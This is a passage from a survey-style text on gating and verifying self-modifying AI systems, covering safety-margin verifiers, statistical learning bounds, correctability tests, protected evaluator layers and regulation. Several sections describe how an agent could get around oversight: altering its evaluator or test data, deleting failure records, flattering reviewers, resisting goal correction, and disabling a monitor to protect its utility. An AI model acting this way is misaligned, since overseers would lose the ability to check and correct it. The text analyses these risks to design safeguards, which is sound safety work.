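Scrivens's verifier starts from a setting of the weights already shown to be safe with a margin *m*. For a robot, *m* might be the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle in a list of test scenarios. A Lipschitz constant *L* limits how far the path can move per unit of change in the weights. Any change smaller than *r* = *m*/*L* moves the path by less than *m*, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in those scenarios. The gate only has to check that the change is smaller than *r*. For the 240-parameter controller, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was about 44.6, so *r* was about 0.0073. In one experiment, the gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

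But those changes were very small. The classifiers had judged random changes about 30 times as large, and the verifier would be expected to accept fewer than one change of that size in a million steps. The comparison of 87 with 500,000 doesn't account for this difference in size.

The verifier is also a classifier, since it compares the size of the change with a threshold. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap assumption fails there. The verifier's advantage comes from the developer knowing a region without unsafe changes, and a developer without that knowledge can't build it.

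Scrivens applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters added to it. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe by this definition, as were 92 of 100 outside it. At 95% confidence, up to 6% of random changes inside the ball could still be unsafe, and a self-modifying agent doesn't choose its changes at random.

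Scrivens calculated the ball's radius from a sampled estimate of *L*, not from a proof. The estimate, 0.168, includes a safety factor of five. With a margin of 16.3, it gives a radius of 97, which Scrivens cut to 2.53. If the estimate held everywhere, every change smaller than 97 would be safe. Scrivens reports only that the eight unsafe changes were larger than 1.5 times the reduced radius, or about 3.8, so the estimate was too low unless all eight exceeded 97. For GPT-2, a mathematically derived constant gives a radius of only 0.00018 per layer, enough for three or four training steps.

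To go further, the developer can move to the edge of the ball, check safety again and draw a new ball. Scrivens did this ten times with a simulated robot arm. When "safe" meant earning at least a minimum reward, the margin grew from 2.9 to 5.6, because improving performance also improved safety. With obstacles added, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run, and progress nearly stopped. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, whereas a gate with a valid *L* would have accepted none.

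The same method let Qwen2.5-7B take 158 of 200 fine-tuning steps without a new safety check. The 42 checks, each with ten adversarial prompts, found no problem. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed, and Scrivens classed the final model as unsafe with a score of 0.98. Yet the radius for the first run used a margin of 1.0, apparently assuming the score could fall to zero before the model became unsafe. If a score of 0.98 is already unsafe, the margin is at most 0.02 and the radius should be at least 50 times smaller.

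A safety margin for a language model therefore requires a measurable safety quantity, evidence that the current model is well within the limit on that quantity, and a valid bound on how fast the quantity changes with the weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) addresses the last requirement by computing a region of weights in which every model meets a given specification, then moving each update into that region. The guarantee holds regardless of the data or algorithm that produced the update. On fine-tuning benchmarks, the method prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without guarantees. However, it depends on having a specification, and nobody has written one for harm.

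### Changes that outgrow the evidence

A self-change can also undermine the evidence for later changes. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers an agent that learns from examples and may change the kinds of model it can use. In one example, the agent classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree *d* can give any *d* + 1 points any labels. An agent with 100 examples that reaches degree 99 can therefore fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so the perfect fit is no evidence about new examples. Each increase in degree allows a fit at least as good as before, so an agent that judged changes by fit alone could have approved them all.

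The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if the set of all models it can reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Even if each version has one fixed function, and therefore a VC dimension of zero, an agent that can switch to any other function can fit any set of labels.

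The proposed gate accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new model must belong to a family, chosen beforehand, whose VC dimension is at most *K*. It must also reduce the error on *n* validation examples by more than twice the possible sampling error, which is roughly √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*), plus a margin *τ*. With *K* = 100, *δ* = 5% and 10,000 examples, the sampling error is about 0.1, so the measured error rate must fall by more than about 20 percentage points plus *τ*. With a million examples, the required drop is about two points plus *τ*. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least *τ*. Because the bound covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the same validation examples, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine needs fresh ones.

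The theorem is sound but has little bearing on present language models. Any agent on fixed hardware can reach only finitely many models, so its VC dimension is finite, but it can still be too large for the bound to be useful. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least proportional to its number of weights, so a model with 27 billion weights would need far more than 27 billion validation examples before the bound became useful. Such models generalise from much less evidence, for reasons the bound doesn't account for. Exceeding the cap therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that learning will fail. The proof also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, but an agent that changes itself may also change which tasks it receives.

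### Whether the agent stays correctable

Even a perfect comparison of two versions doesn't show what the new version will become. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a self-modifying coding agent's benchmark score can differ from the performance of the agents it later produces. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that tests of current behaviour can't certify that an agent is teachable. They call an agent teachable if human corrections still change its behaviour in a general way after any series of permitted self-changes.

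Two agents that learn from task rewards and human corrections can give identical answers even after one has reduced the weight of corrections in its update rule to zero. A test that only compares answers can't distinguish them, because an agent's current answers don't determine how it will respond to training. The difference appears when somebody tries to correct them. This argument doesn't show that real agents tend to lose the ability to learn from corrections.

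The experiment that accompanies the argument gives little support for such a tendency. Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers for either a limited or a longer time, then gave each the same correction. Accuracy on unseen correction examples rose by 0.0050 after limited training and by 0.0044 after longer training. The reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033, were several times the difference between these two gains. The classifiers also did not modify themselves.

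The best reply is that a developer can test correction directly, by training a copy of the agent on a fixed set of corrections and measuring whether its behaviour also changes in related cases. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of test. It is itself a behavioural test, so their argument applies only to behavioural checks that leave out correction. A gate could run the test on every candidate and reject any that had become harder to correct, but it could miss a model that recognised the test and accepted corrections only there.

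No such test covers the indefinite future. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever resist correction or shutdown. The proof again uses the halting problem, with an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program halts. Nayebi also argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, even without revealing the agent's weights to the checker. This result is stated for agents with no chance of a violation within those steps, but sampling can only show that the chance is small. An agent that misbehaves only when 100 coin flips all come up heads would pass any realistic number of trials. Nayebi therefore recommends accepting statistical guarantees and adding detection and response. A developer who repeats the correction test after each change takes the same approach.

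### Soundness at the price of good changes

A gate can be sound, meaning that it accepts only improvements, if it requires a proof of improvement from every candidate and rejects those whose proofs fail, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The impossibility proofs do not rule out soundness by itself, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. A proof that a candidate beats the incumbent must show that the incumbent scores 0, and some programs score 0 only because they run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a computer could find every such program by searching through all proofs, which would solve the halting problem.

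How restrictive this is depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. Requiring proof that a change makes a language model better in general would block nearly every change, because nobody can write such a proof. Guaranteeing a narrower property can be much less restrictive. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that decides for every agent whether it stays within its refund limit, but a developer can still build agents that do. For example, a payment service can refuse every refund above $100, whichever version of the agent requests it. This blocks some legitimate refunds. But as long as the agent can't change the payment service or pay customers by another route, the developer can let it change in any way without checking whether the new version would exceed the limit.

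## Protected parts: keeping the checker out of the system's reach

A payment service can hold every version of an agent to a $100 refund limit only as long as the agent can't edit the service. Most guarantees about self-changing systems depend on a condition of this kind. An error budget limits wrong acceptances only if the system can't alter the evaluator or the record of past attempts. A Simplex fallback protects an aircraft only if the advanced controller can't rewrite the switching rule. A system's protected layer consists of the evaluator, data, rules and records that the system is not permitted to change.

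### What to protect, and how

One gap in the layer can defeat the rest. The table shows what could go wrong with a gate that has a total error budget of 5%.

| Part within the system's reach | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Evaluator or its thresholds | The gate accepts a candidate that should fail |
| Test data | A candidate that can solve 60% of the items, but has the answers to a tenth of them, scores 64% |
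| Record of past attempts | Deleting each failure restores the first attempt's 2.5% risk, so a useless candidate will probably pass within 28 attempts |
| Installer | An untested version goes into service |
| Backup copy | A rollback restores a version that the system has altered |

The simplest protection is to separate permissions. The agent runs under an account that can submit candidates to the gate but can't write to the gate's code or read its test items. Ideally the gate runs on another machine. An instruction in the agent's prompt is no substitute, because the agent may not follow it.

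Signing each accepted version ties the gate's approval to one exact file. When the gate accepts a candidate, it computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. The installer checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses the file unless the signature is valid. It would have refused the withdrawn edit that the 27B model left on disk, because that edit would have had no signature. But a signature protects only the data it covers, so the operator has to sign the agent's memory as well as its weights.

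The evaluator should also share as little as possible with the system it evaluates. In Irregular's experiment, the agent retrained a model that several services used. An evaluator running on that model would have changed too, even if nobody had edited its code.

Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in service, but it can't reverse a payment or retrieve a leaked document. The agent must not control the decision to roll back. The installer also needs a list of withdrawn versions, because an old version with a known fault still carries a valid signature.

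### Influence without access

A system can influence its evaluator's judgments without modifying the evaluator. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* that language models acting as reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. If a gate used such a reviewer to choose between versions of a writing agent, the versions that benefited most from this bias would tend to be selected.

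A proposer can also use the gate's past decisions to learn what the hidden test contains. If the score comes from users' ratings, an agent can raise it by flattering users. A person who makes the decision may rely on a summary written by the agent.

Operators can reduce each of these effects, for instance by using fresh test items, giving less detailed verdicts and having reviewers read the change itself. They can't remove the candidate's influence altogether, because a gate is only useful if its verdict depends on the candidate.

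### Would an agent change its own goals?

Permissions would matter less if the agent had no reason to look for gaps in them. Theorists have studied such incentives in idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility by their own goals. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) asked whether these agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. Their test case, the Simpleton Gambit, offers the agent more reward than it could get any other way if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility maximiser would accept. If it had misjudged the offer, it would get very little reward and could no longer do anything about it.

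A companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gives the agent a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can use the box to set the reward to the maximum of 1. Let *P* be its confidence that it has such a box and *r* the average reward it would earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), since no reward can exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

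*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.6, this means a confidence of 71%.

Agents that pursue a fixed goal or try to predict their observations use the box too. An agent that seeks knowledge mostly avoids it, because observations it has faked contain nothing new.

Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can also change the agent's code, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box acts like an agent whose only goal is survival, since only a change to its code can end its perfect reward. They support these results with arguments instead of proofs, and the survival result covers a simplified case with only two possible programs. Still, the box is a good model of one danger to a protected layer, in which the evaluator is intact but the system controls the data it receives.

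### Judging a change by present goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a more reassuring result for some agents. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with a function that always returns 1. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now, but would win only 5% once its goal no longer depended on winning. If each game counts for 90% as much as the one before, the weights of all future games add up to 10, which gives the following values.

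| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new goal | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the present goal, assuming that its play won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By the present goal, predicting how its play will change | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may therefore damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal.

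The theorem extends this to every change a realistic agent could make to its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If the current policy is the best possible by the original goal, it never adopts a successor that acts worse in some situation that might arise, because doing so would lower the expected utility. Every successor is therefore equally good, and the same argument applies to its successors. *Model-based Utility Functions* had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that even agents that break ties arbitrarily make only harmless changes.

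Real agents meet few of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what each modification will do, but the 27B model that edited itself had to test its edits to learn their effects. The proof also assumes that the outside world responds the same way whether or not the agent has modified itself, which is false if operators notice the modification and intervene.

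More importantly for a protected layer, the theorem covers the agent's goal but not its checker. The chess agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the program that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If its goal is meant to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to stop learning. Preserving a goal can even give the agent a reason to attack the checker. If a monitor interrupts a fifth of the chess agent's games, the value of the agent's future falls from 6 to 4.8, and disabling the monitor restores it to 6.

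*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, because an improved AI could threaten the original for the same reasons a highly capable AI could threaten people. That threat may give an agent a reason not to create a more capable successor, but not a reason to leave its monitor alone. The argument also may not apply to current models. The 27B model edited its weights because researchers asked it to, whatever its own interests were.

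Trained agents may behave differently from ideal ones. When a supervisor sometimes overrides an agent's actions, agents trained with some common reinforcement learning algorithms ignore the overrides, while agents trained with others learn to avoid overrides that reduce reward. Choosing a suitable algorithm can therefore help, but nobody can yet infer from a language model's training what it would do with write access to its evaluator, so permissions are still needed to block that access.

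### Replacing a checker that has gone stale

A frozen checker can become outdated. Like a frozen baseline, it can raise needless alarms. It may also stop being informative, because a test that separates weak candidates can give all strong ones the same score. Iacob and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where long searches for better agents stalled under a fixed evaluator.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluator only at set checkpoints and freezes it in between. At each checkpoint, new evaluators produced by the search compete with the current one on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. The software ranks them by a lower confidence bound on their accuracy, and the current evaluator wins ties. If a new evaluator wins, the software deletes every score the old one gave. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator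 hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

Replacing the evaluator means testing some agents again, so replacements are allowed only at checkpoints, and the gap between checkpoints doubles each time. A run of 1,000 evaluations has ten checkpoints. Even if every replacement required repeating all earlier evaluations, this would add only about 1,000 evaluations in total. Allowing a replacement after every evaluation could add about 500,000.

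A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by a writing agent from this search, compared with 21.8% for a fixed-evaluator agent that took similar resources to find. One of the four reviewers came from the same search, and no human judged the papers in this comparison, so it's unclear whether human readers would prefer them. On mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but the hand-built system got more proofs fully correct.

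The evaluator in this design is not very independent of the agents. In the coding experiments, nine in ten accepted edits changed machinery that the coding agent and its reviewer shared, so a flaw in it could affect both. The parts that need protection are the fixed examples and the rule for replacing evaluators. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed examples also limit what the evaluator can learn to measure. If those examples become outdated, someone outside the search has to replace them.

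### When an AI proposes changes to the monitor's rule

Lanotte studies a monitor whose rule an AI may propose to revise. For example, a hospital's rule might require staff to respond to a low-oxygen alarm within three time steps at least 90% of the time. The designer marks some alarms as protected, such as those the clinical protocol treats as critical, and specifies a response that every version of the rule must require. The AI may propose covering other alarms, making the required response stricter, or changing the deadline and success rate within set ranges. A separate program, the governor, rejects any proposal that drops a protected alarm or the required response.

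These restrictions are not enough, because a rule can keep every protected element while staff fail to respond to the protected alarms. If *w* is the share of alarms that are protected, then

overall success = *w* × (success on protected alarms) + (1 − *w*) × (success on the rest).

With *w* = 1%, the overall success rate can be 99% even if every protected alarm goes unanswered.

In a simulation with 30,000 alarms, about 10% of them protected, the AI proposed extending the deadline from three steps to eight. Staff met the new deadline for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the protected ones. A test of the overall rate accepted the proposal after 3,321 alarms. The AI was a simple statistical model that never received the success rate on protected alarms, so the failure involved no attempt to deceive.

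Lanotte's remedy is to test the protected cases separately. After choosing a proposal, the governor collects new alarms and computes two lower confidence bounds, one on the success rate for all alarms and one for protected alarms only. It accepts the proposal only if both bounds reach their thresholds. This combined test never accepted the eight-step deadline. In another set of simulations, where every protected response failed, the overall test alone accepted the proposal in 767 of 800 runs, and the combined test accepted it in none.

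Protecting rare cases takes a lot of data. With a 90% threshold and a 1.25% risk of error, the governor needs at least 928 protected alarms, even if staff respond to every one in time. If 1% of alarms are protected, it has to wait for about 92,800 alarms in total. When the true success rate on protected alarms was 92%, which is above the threshold, the test did not accept the proposal within the simulated period in any of 100 runs. A sharper statistical test would need less data. In one comparison, an exact binomial test needed a median of 240 observations where Lanotte's needed 1,461, but the exact test is valid only if the observations are independent and equally likely to succeed.

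A new rule also must not change the verdict on old alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds under the three-step rule, the eight-step rule takes effect two steps later, and a nurse responds six steps after the alarm. If the monitor applied the new rule, the late response would count as on time, so an AI could erase pending violations by proposing a looser rule. Lanotte's monitor checks each alarm against the version of the rule in force when it sounded. Old versions therefore keep running until the monitor has resolved all their alarms.

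Like other statistical certificates, this one holds for later cases only if conditions stay the same. The designer also has to choose the protected cases, so a danger that nobody listed gets no separate test. Each version of the rule permits only one attempt at replacing it, so a proposal that never passes blocks all further revision.

### What regulators keep fixed

Aviation regulators usually approve one fixed version of the software. Rushby explains this approach using DO-178B, an earlier standard for flight software. Engineers show that a controller is stable for a model of the aircraft, and the code must then implement the specification exactly. The code should be deterministic, with every part traceable to a requirement, and flight tests check the result.

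An adaptive controller doesn't fit this process, even setting aside the bad precedent of the X-15. It learns its model of the aircraft in flight, so engineers can't verify its stability against that model beforehand. The adaptation mechanism and the basic controller also share the control task and can interfere with each other. Rushby thinks advanced control theory could overcome both difficulties, but he sees the requirement for a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm as a further obstacle. This objection is debatable for simple adaptive controllers, because their adaptation law is fixed and produces the same gains from the same inputs, but it is much stronger for a system that can rewrite that law.

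Adaptive control is most attractive for damaged aircraft, but Rushby finds it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, since any part of any control surface might break off. He considers an automatic switch to an adaptive controller after damage impossible to certify, and expects that pilots would never use a manual switch. For ordinary flight, he favours the Simplex architecture, which combines certified fallback controllers with an uncertified adaptive one. Conventional aircraft often need as many as 30 sets of gains, each certified. Fallback controllers could work with far fewer, because they have to be safe but don't have to perform well.

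The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI similarly separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the same year covers models trained and frozen before approval, but not learning in operation.

Medical regulation in the US allows more change. The advance plans that the AEGIS software runs are called predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits one with its device, including an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes quickly, without a new submission. Changing the plan itself, including its rules for judging the model, is slower because it generally requires a new submission and separate permission.

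The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it at the initial conformity assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. The Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This addresses one form of indirect influence that separate permissions alone would not prevent.

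The American and European rules place these duties on the manufacturer or provider. If a system rewrote its own test protocol, the change would fall outside the approved plan, but the regulator might not learn of it unless the company noticed and reported it. Such rules therefore work only if the company also protects its tests and records by technical means.

No comparable rules exist for general AI systems that improve themselves. In *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced an $875,000 project with the Future of Life Institute to develop some. In recursive self-improvement, each improved version of a system helps produce the next. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds and develop ways to monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour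 and to escalate problems. It describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

Configuration is a promising basis for a threshold because it's easier to check than capability. An auditor can read a list of permissions to see whether an agent can train a model, deploy it and alter the tests, while estimates of capability depend on benchmarks. Under such a threshold, Irregular's agent would have needed stronger safeguards before it retrained anything, because it could both train and deploy the model it ran on.
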